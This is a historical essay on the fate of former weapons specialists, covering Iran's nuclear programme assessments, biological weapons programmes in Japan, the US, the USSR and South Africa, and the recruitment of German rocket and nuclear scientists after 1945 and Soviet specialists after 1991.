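Academics build careers by publishing, so research is hard to keep secret in a university. Hassan Rouhani, then Iran's chief nuclear negotiator, complained in a 2004 speech that things the government had kept hidden had "appeared in the form of master's and PhD dissertations or published scientific papers". Gerami (2014), in *Background on the 'Possible Military Dimensions' of Iran's Nuclear Program*, links the remark to students who had worked with Amad scientists.

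One thesis became evidence in the IAEA's investigation. Inspectors asked about published calculations that resembled secret studies described by foreign governments. Iran replied that the papers came from one person's doctoral research, and in April 2015 it showed the inspectors the thesis. They noted matching passages and some matching values. The same researcher may have done both the open and the secret work, or a forger may have copied from the published papers. The IAEA did not say which explanation it preferred. From all its information, it concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, but it called the calculations incomplete and fragmented.

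### Did the programme end?

In December 2007, the US intelligence agencies published a summary of their view, which World Politics Review reprinted as *NIE on Iran's Nuclear Weapons*. The table compares it with the other main assessments.

| Assessment | Up to late 2003 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies, 2007 | Nuclear weapons programme | Halted, with the option kept open |
| IAEA, 2015 | Coordinated effort | Some uncoordinated activities; no credible indications after 2009 |
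| Institute for Science and International Security, 2018 | Programme to build five warheads | Smaller, dispersed programme |
| Iran | No weapons programme | No weapons programme |
| US agencies, March 2025 | Programme that Iran then suspended | Not building a weapon |
| IAEA, May 2025 | Undeclared structured programme | No credible indications of a continuing one |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a programme. In the American estimate, the programme meant weapon design and secret enrichment-related work, and excluded Iran's declared civilian enrichment. By that definition, a physicist who moves to a university and does open research has left the programme. Albright and colleagues would still count him as part of it if the state had put him there to preserve his expertise.

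The American agencies' estimate was also less reassuring than its first sentence implied. The agencies had high confidence in the halt but only moderate confidence that the work had not resumed, as Iran Watch's *U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran Concludes that Iran's Nuclear Weapon Effort* (2007) points out. Goodman and Bowen (2008), in *Behind Iran’s nuclear weapons “halt”*, thought the finding of a halt had removed any grounds for military action for the foreseeable future, which helps explain why people argued over it so fiercely.

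Sources disagree about whether the work after 2003 was coordinated. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that it was not, although it had reported in 2011 that Fakhrizadeh kept the main organising role. Iran Watch considers the smaller covert effort coordinated. The IAEA had also acknowledged in 2011 that it knew much less about the years after 2003, so its failure to find a coordinated effort is only moderate evidence that none existed.

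Albright and colleagues have strong evidence of what officials planned in 2003, including the planning document, which says that covert work would aim to complete the existing timetable for building weapons. They have much less evidence that anyone followed this plan, and they accept that the archive cannot settle the programme's current status. The evidence best supports the view that Iran stopped its organised effort to build weapons, deliberately kept many of the people and records, and allowed some relevant studies to continue for several years.

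Iran's complete denial is the least convincing account. In 2008 it called the documents the IAEA then held forgeries, but it confirmed some of the names of people, places and organisations in them. Tasnim News Agency's *IAEA Releases Report on PMD in Iran’s Nuclear Program* presented the IAEA's 2015 assessment as confirmation that there was no credible sign of suspicious work, but it also quoted the assessment's finding of a coordinated effort before the end of 2003.

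The day after Netanyahu presented the archive, the IAEA (2018) repeated its 2015 conclusions. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003. In a May 2025 report, the IAEA linked three undeclared sites to a structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s, but found no credible indications that such a programme was continuing.

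On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, mainly because it had not explained undeclared nuclear material and sites. The board did not find that Iran was building a weapon. Iran responded by announcing a third enrichment site, as Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution* reported. Israel attacked the next day.

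### What people, posts and papers can reveal

Outsiders can often find out where a former specialist works, whom he publishes with and who pays for the research. But they have to infer why the state wants him there, as they did with the engineers Iraq kept in state companies.

Concealment is somewhat stronger evidence of a weapons programme than a university post or a military contract. The Institute of Applied Physics shared SPND's address but used a different name, and Fakhrizadeh once reprimanded staff for using military scientists' real names. But sanctions and the risk of assassination also gave Iranian scientists reasons to hide their employers, whatever they were working on.

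Publications have a similar weakness. Gorwitz and colleagues surveyed several hundred recent Iranian papers and selected 157 for closer study because they might be relevant to weapons. The team concluded that Iran was probably violating the 2015 agreement's ban on modelling nuclear explosives. Many of the papers used computer programs that civilian reactor engineers use worldwide. The team did not compare them with papers from a country that has reactors but no suspected weapons programme, which would have shown whether Iran's output was unusual. They also treated civilian explanations as possible cover stories, which makes their conclusion difficult to disprove.

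The specialists have rarely stated their intentions directly. Shortly before he died in the June 2025 attacks, Abbasi-Davani said on Iranian television that Iran could make nuclear weapons and that he would work on them if asked. Taken at face value, this implies that he had not yet been asked.

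## Continued work under a medical or defensive purpose: biological programmes

Biologists who leave a weapons programme seldom have to separate work they can explain to outsiders from work they cannot, as Iranian officials did with their nuclear research. Weapons biologists grow dangerous microbes, study how these cause disease, test treatments on animals and protect themselves from infection. People who develop vaccines or diagnostic tests do much the same work in the same kinds of laboratory. Most former weapons biologists can therefore find related work without retraining, sometimes in the same building.

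States that join the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promise not to develop or keep microbes or toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people, justifies both the kind and the amount. The convention does not list forbidden skills or experiments, and whether a stock of bacteria is legal depends on how much there is and what the owner wants it for. The convention has no inspectors to check the amount or the purpose.

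Even the people doing the research may not know its purpose. In the 1980s, scientists at Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, a secret military front company near Pretoria, tried to develop a contraceptive vaccine. Gould and Folb's *Project Coast* (2002) gives several explanations of its purpose. The programme's commander told Schalk van Rensburg, who oversaw the research, that the vaccine was for women soldiers in an Angolan rebel movement. Daan Goosen, the company's first managing director, testified that the aim was to give it to black South African women without their knowledge. The chief researcher denied knowing of any such aim, or even that the project was military. The World Health Organization was supporting contraceptive research at the time, and the experiments could have looked much the same whatever their purpose. The company never produced a usable vaccine.

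A laboratory's openness is a more practical test of its purpose than its staff's skills are. A laboratory with a hidden aim has to restrict publication and visits by foreign scientists, both of which a defensive laboratory can allow. But defence ministries also have honest reasons for secrecy, since publishing the gaps in a country's vaccine stocks would help an enemy choose a weapon.

The table compares four closures in which many of the staff could continue in medicine or defence.

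| Programme | Closure | Known staff | Where staff went | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Unit 731 | August 1945 | 3,607 on a roster from that January | Medical schools, public health, drug companies | American interrogators; Soviet trial of 12 captured servicemen |
| United States, Fort Detrick | November 1969 | No reliable figure | Army medical defence, cancer research | Congress; a Soviet visit in 1991 |
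| Soviet Union, Biopreparat | April 1992 | About 30,000, by a former deputy head's estimate | The same institutes, other trades, emigration | British and American visits, but not to military institutes |
| South Africa, Project Coast | January 1995 | 31 technical staff at the biological company; about 200 people at the chemical one | Private laboratories and business; some struggled to find posts | British and American experts in 1994; Truth Commission in 1998 |

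### Japan: immunity in return for data

Unit 731 of the Japanese army, near Harbin in occupied China, killed thousands of prisoners in experiments and spread disease among Chinese civilians. Its staff blew up the site in August 1945 as Soviet troops approached, and most of them returned to Japan. The unit's roster, which Japan's National Archives released in 2018, lists only 52 army doctors and 49 engineers, a grade that also covered civilian scientists. It also lists more than a thousand medical orderlies.

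Between 1945 and 1947, four teams of investigators came to Japan from Camp Detrick, the American biological weapons laboratory in Maryland. The Japanese scientists told them little until American officials assured them that war crimes prosecutors would not see their answers. Edwin Hill, who led the last team, reported that the data had cost 250,000 yen, which he called a pittance, and that American laboratories could not have obtained such results because of "scruples attached to human experimentation". His opinion of the data deserves some caution because he was defending a deal his government had already made.

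The Americans wanted Unit 731's explicit knowledge (reports, tissue samples and interviews) and mostly left the scientists in Japan. Because they had immunity, the scientists also did not have to explain their war records to employers. Ryoichi Naito, an army doctor close to the unit's founder, helped set up a commercial blood bank in 1950. It grew into the drug company Green Cross, which employed Masaji Kitano, who had commanded the unit for part of the war. Hisato Yoshimura, who had conducted frostbite experiments on prisoners, became president of a medical university in Kyoto.

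Nobody is known to have monitored what these men did with their skills. Japan did not restart the programme, probably more because of its defeat and post-war politics than because of any loss of ability. The Soviet Union tried twelve captured servicemen at Khabarovsk in 1949, and American officials dismissed the trial as propaganda.

### The United States: one base, two new employers

According to the Military Health System's *Human Subject Research at Fort Detrick* (2015), the American programme was intended from 1943 both to defend against biological attack and to provide weapons for retaliation. The Army therefore already had a defensive programme to which it could move people when President Nixon ended the offensive programme in November 1969. It gave the defensive work to a new medical research institute, USAMRIID, which took over some of the same laboratories and staff, as the Los Angeles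 Times' *Biodefense Lab on the Defensive* reports.

A cancer research centre took over much of the rest of the base. In October 1971 Nixon ordered the Army to hand over 68 acres and 67 buildings, according to the National Cancer Institute's *About NCI Frederick*. DeVine writes in *Frederick National Laboratory Celebrates 40 Years* that a contractor opened the centre in June 1972 with 21 employees and had 193 three months later. Such fast hiring would have been difficult without trained people living nearby. However, the centre opened 31 months after the programme ended, and a scientist who lost his job in 1970 could hardly have waited for it. The government also turned the biological warfare facilities at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas into a toxicology centre, according to a note to Nixon's speech at Fort Detrick.

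Bill Patrick was among those who stayed at Detrick after 1969 to do defensive work. *Germs*, a 2001 book by the journalists Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad, describes him as one of the weapons programme's main problem solvers, with five patents and his own division. A biologist doing defensive work could keep up his microbiology but had no lawful way to practise turning microbes into weapons, and recruits could not learn it from him on the job. In 1992, when American officials wanted an expert to question a senior Soviet weapons scientist, they chose Patrick, who had already retired. Defensive work had preserved the staff's general skills much better than their specifically offensive ones.

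A defensive programme can also recover offensive skills to study a threat. In 2001, *Germs* revealed that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet biological bomblet, and that a Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ plant from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. The plant made only harmless microbes. Officials argued about whether the bomblet was legal, because the convention's exception for protective work covers microbes and toxins but does not mention delivery systems. The government had not declared either project to the convention's other members.

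After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, many governments expanded their defensive research. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley later argued that these efforts were counterproductive because they were more likely to persuade others to seek biological weapons than to dissuade them (abstract in the Pandora Report's *Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Bioweapons Proliferation*). The FBI eventually blamed the letters on Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at USAMRIID. He died in 2008 before any trial, and a National Academies panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had learned his skills in permitted defensive work.

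American bodies have carried out most of the checks on Fort Detrick. In 1975 the CIA admitted to a Senate committee that one of its chemists had kept a stock of toxins from the base that Nixon had ordered destroyed. Williams reports in *CDC Shuts Down Army Lab's Disease Research* that USAMRIID had to suspend research on dangerous pathogens in 2019 after the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, found safety lapses. The agency was checking whether the laboratory could contain its microbes, not whether it had a lawful reason to keep them.

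In December 1991, a Soviet delegation toured Fort Detrick and Pine Bluff. One member, Ken Alibek, was first deputy head of Biopreparat, the main civilian arm of the Soviet weapons programme. By his own account, he had believed that the Americans were still making biological weapons and saw on the tour that they had stopped. His superiors still wanted a report that the American programme was continuing. He emigrated to the United States the following year and was the scientist whom Patrick questioned.

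### The Soviet Union: a cover story becomes a business

The Soviet government set up Biopreparat in the 1970s, after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Officially it made medicines and vaccines. Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected to Britain in 1989, revealed the size of the hidden weapons programme to Western governments. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts obstructed them and denied any offensive purpose.

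President Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive work in April 1992. That September, Russia told Britain and the United States that it had halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30%. Biopreparat lost most of its state money but survived as a partly commercial company, dependent on the civilian business that had previously been its cover. Iraq's Al Hakam plant had used a similar cover, but inspectors demolished it.

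Many Biopreparat scientists stayed at their institutes on very low pay, and some later received foreign grants. Others left for better-paid trades or went abroad. Vector, a former weapons institute in Siberia, still holds one of the world's two authorised collections of smallpox virus and developed a Covid-19 vaccine in 2020. Pasechnik and Alibek both moved into defensive research for countries they had once prepared weapons against.

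In September 1992, Britain, the United States and Russia agreed that their experts would visit one another's civilian sites first and military sites later. Western teams saw more of the former Biopreparat network in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited Western sites, including Pfizer plants. The three governments then failed to agree on terms for military visits. Russia's military biological institutes at Sergiyev Posad, Kirov and Yekaterinburg have never admitted foreign inspectors under the agreement, so outsiders could check the scientists moving into civilian work but not those the army had kept.

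### American accusations against Russia

American officials have accused Moscow of breaking the convention, with varying confidence, for more than forty years. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* quotes a 1984 finding that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme. The programme was large and hidden, and Pasechnik and Yeltsin later confirmed that it existed. The finding also accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for use in war. This accusation was probably wrong, since many scientists now think that the samples American agencies published as evidence of toxin attacks in south-east Asia were bee droppings.

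In the 2010s the US government used more cautious language. An opinion article in The Daily Signal summarised the complaint as Russia's failure to document whether it had dismantled its old programme. In 2021 the State Department assessed that Russia maintains an offensive programme in violation of the convention. The State Department (2025) again included Russia, along with China, North Korea and Iran, in the biological part of its annual compliance report.

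Russia denies having such a programme and makes its own accusations. In May 2026 a deputy foreign minister, Dmitry Lyubinsky, claimed that the United States and Ukraine had been developing components of biological weapons near Russia's borders (TASS, *Washington, Kiev implementing military-biological program in Ukraine*). Both countries reject this, and in 2022 the UN Security Council voted down a Russian proposal to investigate. Lyubinsky also said that the United States had blocked a legally binding protocol to the convention since 2001. The United States did withdraw from the negotiations on that protocol, which were meant to create a way of verifying compliance.

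There is little public evidence against Russia. The State Department (2023) published only what it could release without exposing classified information, so its conclusion appears with little support. In 2024 the Washington Post published satellite images of new buildings at Sergiyev Posad, some of which looked like high-containment laboratories, which an army would need for defence as well as for attack. Secret intelligence may well justify the State Department's confidence, but outsiders can't tell. Russia's denial is equally hard to check because the country refuses to open the military institutes.

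### What former weapons biologists could take with them

In the 1990s many Western officials feared that a hostile state could obtain a biological weapon by hiring a few impoverished Soviet scientists. Drawing partly on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that this fear exaggerates what individuals know and underrates the importance of the organisation around them.

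Living material behaves unpredictably, so a procedure that works in one laboratory may fail in another or on a larger scale. The original researchers have to work with production and testing staff to solve such problems, and managers can make this collaboration easy or almost impossible. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) develops this argument in *Barriers to bioweapons*, calling the American programme a scientific success but an operational failure, and the Soviet one a case of "failed integration".

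In the 1980s, Alibek's team at Stepnogorsk, a Biopreparat plant in Kazakhstan, had to mass-produce a weapon that military scientists had already developed. The team had written instructions and help from experienced military staff, but still needed several years. Secrecy between institutes and rivalry between Biopreparat and the army made such transfers harder. After Kazakhstan became independent, many of the Russian specialists left. Those who remained had equipment designed for weapons production and managers with no experience of finding customers. A foreign recruiter who hired a former Stepnogorsk employee would not have gained the organised team that had eventually made the plant work.

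Ouagrham-Gormley finds the same limits in smaller programmes, including those of South Africa and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. She thinks secrecy makes these limits worse, because people hiding from outsiders also share less with one another. Dividing the staff of a covert programme protects the secret but prevents them from learning what they need to know.

Her interviewees, like the nuclear designers who spoke to MacKenzie and Spinardi, had some reason to emphasise how difficult their work was. The Soviet programme also produced weapons in large quantities despite poor management. Her findings are most convincing about a state trying to rebuild a military programme from scattered staff, and less reassuring about a small attack, which needs far less production and coordination. Some of the skills have also become common since these programmes closed, as American officials pointed out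 when a South African scientist offered them his collection.

### South Africa: front companies and their former staff

Project Coast began in 1981. Its military commander, the cardiologist Wouter Basson, ran the research through front companies, and Roodeplaat was the one that did the biological work. Roodeplaat presented itself as a contract laboratory, and about 15% of its projects really were private work, some of which its scientists published. Gould and Folb count 31 technical staff, made up of 11 graduates and 20 technicians, in six departments. Each department had one expert and lost most of its knowledge if that person left.

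Some staff at the front companies did not know they worked for the military. Lucia Steenkamp, a chemist at Delta G Scientific, the chemical company, did doctoral research related to AIDS and reported on it to Basson every four months. She took him for a representative of the state arms company. Ten years later she still believed the research was classified.

The government began to privatise the companies in 1990. At Roodeplaat, it ended the research contracts and paid compensation, of which nine people received about 18 million rand. Just over half of this went to a company and a trust belonging to the managing director, Wynand Swanepoel. The nine did not include Goosen, who had left in 1986, or most of the technical staff. The agriculture department later bought the site for research on protecting plants. Some scientists had a harder time after testifying about their work in 1998 to the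 Truth and Reconciliation Commission, the public inquiry into apartheid-era crimes. Gould and Folb report that colleagues were reluctant to work with several of them.

The government did not keep good control of the records and microbes that the staff had produced. Officials copied technical records onto 13 optical disks and locked the disks in a safe that nobody could open alone. But scientists told Gould and Folb that they had kept their own reports, and in 1997 investigators found trunks of project documents at the home of one of Basson's associates. No record shows that anyone destroyed the microbe collection at Roodeplaat. Roodeplaat's chief microbiologist said he had given it to a colleague, who he believed would destroy it.

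The main outside checks were the United States and Britain, whose ambassadors asked President de Klerk in April 1994 for a full briefing on the programme and a more honest declaration under the convention. Both countries also worried about Basson, who had been travelling to Libya since the army dismissed him in 1993, on what he and his associates described as business. At the urging of both countries, the South African government re-employed him in 1995 to bring him back under military control. Unusually, the government wanted to keep him away from other employers and had no plans to use his weapons skills.

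South Africa's declarations remained misleading. They left out the research on killing individuals and described a defensive programme that ran from 1987 to 1992, although Project Coast's documents showed biological work from 1983 to 1994. Rappert, Tandwa and Gould find in *Verification and Transparency* that other governments nevertheless came to trust South Africa's commitment to the convention, and that this trust did not depend on full disclosure. A court acquitted Basson of all charges in 2002.

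### Daan Goosen's offer to the FBI

Goosen was a vet who came to weapons work through ordinary medical research. In the PBS interview *Dr. Daan Goosen*, he recalls that he and Basson first worked together on treating injured patients. Warrick and Mintz (2003) report in *Lethal Legacy* that after Project Coast he ran a private vaccine laboratory with hundreds of bacterial strains, at least half of them from the programme. He told them that many of his former colleagues had also kept samples and papers for research with commercial uses.

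After the anthrax letters of 2001, Goosen offered to share with the Pentagon the programme's research on vaccines and treatments. Officials arranged a meeting with an American vaccine company in January 2002, but their interest soon faded. A retired South African general then put him in touch with two former CIA men, who took a larger proposal to the FBI. The United States would get the whole collection in exchange for $5 million and permission for Goosen and up to 19 associates and relatives to move there. In May Goosen supplied a sample, and Army scientists at Fort Detrick confirmed that it was what he had claimed.

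The FBI turned Goosen down. Officials told Warrick and Mintz that the collection was genuine but unimpressive, because students could by then do genetic work that had been advanced when Project Coast did it. They also saw no reason to act without telling a friendly government. The FBI informed the South African authorities, who searched Goosen's laboratory, took nothing and never charged him.

The participants disagreed about what each side had wanted. The Mail & Guardian's *Bid to hijack SA bio-stocks* (2003) presented the affair as an American plot to remove South Africa's stocks, and Goosen said he had signed the contract reluctantly. In a Reuters interview summarised by OODA Loop, he denied trying to sell his expertise for $5 million. However, the contract specified that price and forbade him to tell the South African government, which is hard to reconcile with his wish for open cooperation.

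Jeffrey Bale, who was studying the South African programmes at the Monterey Institute, thought the FBI should have accepted the offer because it was better for Goosen to work with the United States than with anyone else. The FBI had good grounds for thinking the bacteria were not worth $5 million, but the question of what to do about the scientists remained. The United States was already spending tens of millions of dollars to employ former Soviet weapons scientists. Such payments would have been politically difficult in South Africa. Chandré Gould, who had investigated Project Coast for the Truth Commission, told Warrick and Mintz that most South Africans would have found it "galling" to see their government look after these scientists.

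South Africa's intelligence service relied on informal contact instead. It had been in touch with Goosen for years but, according to the newspaper, did not know about the contract. Goosen claimed he had told the service of his plans. In *The secrecy of science* (Mail & Guardian, 2003), Gould argued that Goosen had no right to keep material from the programme and that officials should have reacted when he set up a high-technology laboratory. The service's director general, Vusi Mavimbela, told the Mail & Guardian that controls were sufficient, but admitted that many former scientists did not work with the government and that some had left the country. Goosen kept his laboratory, and more people asked about buying its contents once the story became public.

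## Recruitment by other states and armed groups

Daan Goosen offered the FBI microbes, papers and people from one laboratory together. Foreign recruiters rarely get all three. Most approach individual specialists, and what they gain depends on the people and materials each specialist brings.

A single specialist can answer questions and recognise mistakes. Carrigan describes how Iranian engineers lost centrifuges, and probably weeks of work, before they traced the failures to a trivial assembly error. An experienced specialist might have noticed it on the first day. But specialists are useful only to people who have got far enough to make such mistakes, and they usually know only their own part of the work.

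A team can also divide the work, check its own results and train local staff. If it brings its records and equipment, it does not have to repeat old measurements or rebuild its tools. Some recruiters have wanted only the records, as the Americans did when they took Unit 731's data and left most of its scientists in Japan.

### Germany's rocket team goes west

In 1945 the United States came close to acquiring a whole weapons programme. Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of Germany's V-2 rocket, and most of his senior staff chose to surrender to the Americans. Smithsonian magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* quotes one engineer as explaining that they despised the French, feared the Soviets and did not think the British could afford them. In June about 1,000 engineers and relatives moved into the American zone just ahead of the Red Army. Freighters carried captured equipment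 and documents across the Atlantic. Library of Social Science's *Wernher von Braun’s “Rocket Team” and America’s Military-Industrial Complex* judges the people more valuable than the equipment and documents, which is plausible but hard to test because the Americans had both.

The American military set up a recruitment scheme, Project Overcast, on 20 July 1945. It renamed the scheme Paperclip the following March, after protests about employing former enemies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Paperclip*. The scheme was a small part of the Allied effort to take German technology, as the conference talk *Stealing Nazi Science* explains.

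Hagmann's *Physicists as reparations?* (2023) explains that officials wanted to use German expertise in fields where American research lagged ("exploitation") and to keep specialists away from the Soviet Union ("denial"). Denial became the main aim as the Cold War set in. A secret American list from 1949 named Austrian citizens whose return to Austria "should be forestalled at all costs", because Vienna lay in the middle of the Soviet zone. The list included the physicists Lise Meitner, Erwin Schrödinger and Wolfgang Pauli, none of whom had built weapons for Germany.

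A government that recruits specialists to keep them from working for others can end up with people it has no use for. Editha Karl-Kroupa, a chemist who specialised in radioactive elements, reached New York in June 1953. Her recruiters had achieved their aim once she left Europe, but most government laboratories were not interested in her or expected trouble with her security clearance. Officials wrote to more than twenty companies on her behalf, and she waited over six months before Monsanto hired her.

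Most Paperclip specialists came by invitation, and some of those invited refused because they wanted to rebuild German research. Those who accepted often arrived without a valid visa and lived under military custody. Hans Ziegler, an electrical engineer, joined the Army's Signal Corps laboratories in New Jersey in 1947. An officer reported on his behaviour on and off the job, and investigators checked his private letters. Two years later an escort took him over the border at Niagara Falls so he could re-enter the country legally. Investigators also asked about Nazi Party membership, but it did not disqualify anyone.

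Paperclip and related schemes had brought 642 specialists to the United States by the end of 1952. The historian Michael Neufeld puts the eventual number from Germany and Austria at about 900. Hagmann warns that the totals are uncertain because the surviving case files include people who never left Europe, and because historians do not know exactly when the last successor scheme ended.

Many of them stayed because they were treated well. Of the first 16 specialists at the New Jersey laboratories to receive permanent residence, 11 were still there about twenty years later. Ziegler became the laboratories' chief scientist and went back to Europe to recruit others. The government lost some recruits to American companies. Kurt Lehovec, a Czech physicist, left in 1952 because industry paid much more. His 1959 patent became one of the founding patents of the integrated circuit.

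Hagmann argues that people have focused on the rockets and overlooked what the recruits contributed to electronics, optics and timekeeping. The rocket team did fairly little in its first five years, when the Army mostly had it launch captured V-2s and advise American companies. It did its famous work, including the Saturn V rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, after the government gave it a large programme and thousands of American colleagues.

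### The Soviet removals of October 1946

Soviet recruiters reached the V-2 rocket factory after the best engineers had left. Boris Chertok, a Soviet engineer sent to investigate the V-2, secretly sent emissaries into the American zone to offer high salaries, food rations and, above all, permission to stay in Germany. Few accepted. The most important recruit was Helmut Gröttrup, an expert on the rocket's flight controls. Chertok thought that Gröttrup, and especially his wife, Irmgard, wanted to stay in Germany. Historians suggest that his left-wing views and reluctance to play a minor part on von Braun's team also influenced his decision.

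Gröttrup soon had hundreds of Germans working for him at a Soviet institute in central Germany, and by 1946 they were producing rockets again. In May 1946 Stalin secretly ordered the work and the Germans moved to Russia. Ivan Serov, the Soviet secret police chief in Germany, received a list of 2,200 specialists to remove from Germany. RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow* lists their fields as aviation, nuclear technology, rocketry, electronics, radar and chemistry.

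Early on 22 October 1946, soldiers and interpreters woke the families and told them to pack. They offered help with the furniture and promised a five-year contract. Soviet accounts suggest that 92 trains took as many as 7,000 people east, only about 500 of them rocket engineers and their relatives. Gröttrup asked when he could go home, and the minister in charge of missiles told him he could leave once he was able to fly round the world in a rocket.

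Living conditions varied. The Gröttrups had a six-room villa near Moscow and a BMW with a driver, while other families shared a crowded mansion. From the start, about half the rocket specialists lived on Gorodomlya, an island in a lake 200 miles from Moscow. They had a school, a social club and a tennis court, which they built themselves, but there was also barbed wire, and they needed an escort to leave.

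The German specialists objected more to how little the Soviet authorities let them do. Sergei Korolev, who was building his own rocket organisation, saw them as competitors. Valentin Glushko, the leading engine designer, gave the Germans working for him jobs such as designing foundations for industrial buildings. Gröttrup's group proposed an improved missile that Soviet reviewers liked, but nobody built it. In December 1948 Gröttrup told a visiting delegation that further work was pointless unless his group could do experiments. The Soviet government had cut the group off from testing, so it could not learn from the missiles it designed.

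Historians disagree about how much this team contributed. Chertok wrote that there were no German "birth marks" on the rocket that launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. Olaf Przybilski of the Technical University of Dresden pointed out that the conical shape of Korolev's largest rockets strongly resembled one the Germans had proposed. Smithsonian magazine concludes that the Germans did not design Sputnik or its rocket, but that their ideas influenced Soviet designers and sped up their work. That is probably fair, since Chertok had a national achievement to defend and two groups solving the same problem can arrive at similar shapes.

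### What German nuclear specialists added

The Soviet nuclear programme made better use of its German specialists, though it kept them away from work on the weapon itself. The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957) describes about 400 scientists and technicians, some of whom volunteered while others were coerced or picked out of prisoner-of-war camps. The Soviet authorities set up parallel groups to work on the same problems, one with both German and Soviet members and one entirely Soviet. The all-Soviet group received the Germans' results, but the Germans seldom if ever saw its findings.

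The CIA estimated that one German team had probably brought forward Soviet production of uranium metal by 6 to 12 months. It doubted that any of the Germans had contributed directly to weapons. Their indirect contribution was larger, because they trained Soviet staff, built laboratories and freed Soviet scientists to concentrate on the most secret work.

*German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) gives a much higher estimate. It concludes that German resources saved the Soviet Union up to five years, but it counts materials as well as people, so the two estimates measure different things. Soviet teams had seized enough uranium in Germany to supply their first reactors, and for several years nearly all their electronic components were German. Oleynikov had worked at a Russian nuclear weapons centre, where colleagues generally played down the German role, which makes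 his figure more credible than it would be from a German veteran. He also accepts that the Germans remained "on tap, not on top" and that the first Soviet bomb followed an American design.

The Soviet government worried about the knowledge its German specialists would take home, so in 1952 it moved most of the remaining nuclear specialists to the Black Sea coast, stopped their secret work and let them publish for the first time. This cooling-off period lasted about two and a half years. A joint British and American programme called DRAGON tried to identify the Germans in Soviet nuclear work and find out when they were due back. The National Security Archive mentions DRAGON in its notes on one of these scientists, Heinz Barwich.

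Soviet recruiters found Gernot Zippe in a prisoner-of-war camp, and he spent years developing centrifuges with the German physicist Max Steenbeck. He went home in 1956 after two years in a transit camp, but in his case the delay did not have the effect the Soviet authorities presumably wanted. At a conference in 1957 he realised that his old group had been ahead of Western researchers. The Soviet Union had no authority over him once he had left, and he later repeated the experiments at the University of Virginia. In 1960 West Germany classified all its centrifuge research at the request of the United States. According to Oleynikov, this line of work went on to shape European and Japanese enrichment plants, and Pakistan and Iraq also used it.

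### German engineers in Egypt

Some specialists from wartime Germany later worked for more than one foreign state. Ferdinand Brandner, an Austrian engine designer, spent years as a captive working for the Soviet aircraft industry and later led the development of a jet engine in Egypt. President Nasser's government was also hiring German rocket engineers. Wolfgang Pilz, who became one of the rocket project's leaders, had worked on rockets in Germany during the war and then for the French government. Several of the other engineers came from a jet propulsion institute in Stuttgart.

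In July 1962 Egypt launched four rockets and then paraded others through Cairo. Nasser claimed they could hit any target south of Beirut, meaning Israel. According to Ronen Bergman's *Rise and Kill First*, a 2018 history of Israeli assassinations, Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, had known almost nothing about the project and responded with kidnapping, letter bombs and threats to the engineers' families. One bomb blinded the secretary of Pilz, one of the engineers, and another killed five Egyptian workers.

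Israel later used quieter methods, such as urging West German politicians to find the engineers better jobs at home. Most of the engineers had left Egypt by the middle of the decade. The effect of the job offers is difficult to separate from that of the bombs, and Egypt was also running short of money.

The foreign engineers had given Egypt a rocket that flew, but not a guidance system good enough to make it a useful weapon. They had been a small part of a very large organisation, and they depended on parts bought in Europe. Egyptian industry could not supply the skills they lacked, so the project faded once they left. Von Braun's group, by contrast, had moved to the United States, which had thousands of engineers and a large aircraft industry, and much of its work could have continued without it.

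### The exodus that governments expected in 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up, Western governments expected its weapons scientists to be recruited abroad, much as German scientists had been in 1945, but by more dangerous states. The scientists were losing their wages, and Libya, North Korea and Pakistan all wanted nuclear expertise.

An incident in late 1992 seemed to confirm the fear that other states would recruit weapons specialists. Russian security officers at a Moscow airport stopped a group of missile specialists and their families on their way to North Korea. The specialists came from the Makeyev design bureau in the Urals, which built submarine missiles. Accounts differ about the date and the number of specialists, but most put the whole party at about sixty people. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) tells the story of one specialist, who had been earning less than workers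 at a local dairy. The North Koreans had reportedly offered about $1,200 a month. Some of the group believed that the Russian government had approved the trip, because the recruiter, a Russian, said he had official support.

This was an attempt to hire part of a team, which would have been far more useful to North Korea than the same number of unconnected individuals. Some people or drawings may have reached the country by other routes, because it later built a missile that outside analysts thought was based on one of the bureau's designs. Most of the missile's flight tests in 2016 failed, and a full team with its test records would presumably have done better.

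Nothing on that scale is known to have succeeded anywhere else. Carrigan found that former Soviet scientists emigrated in large numbers, but to Western countries. She argues that states with successful nuclear programmes almost never recruit foreigners for significant parts of the work. They send their own scientists abroad, often under a civilian energy programme, and then bring them home. Waldo Stumpf, who later headed South Africa's nuclear body, worked on a German reactor project in Karlsruhe, and five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States.

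If she is right, Western governments were wrong to pay so much attention to Russians who might leave and so little to foreigners who came to Russia to learn. By 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites. Running a civilian reactor is very different from designing a weapon, but the trainees went home to an organisation that could use what they had learned.

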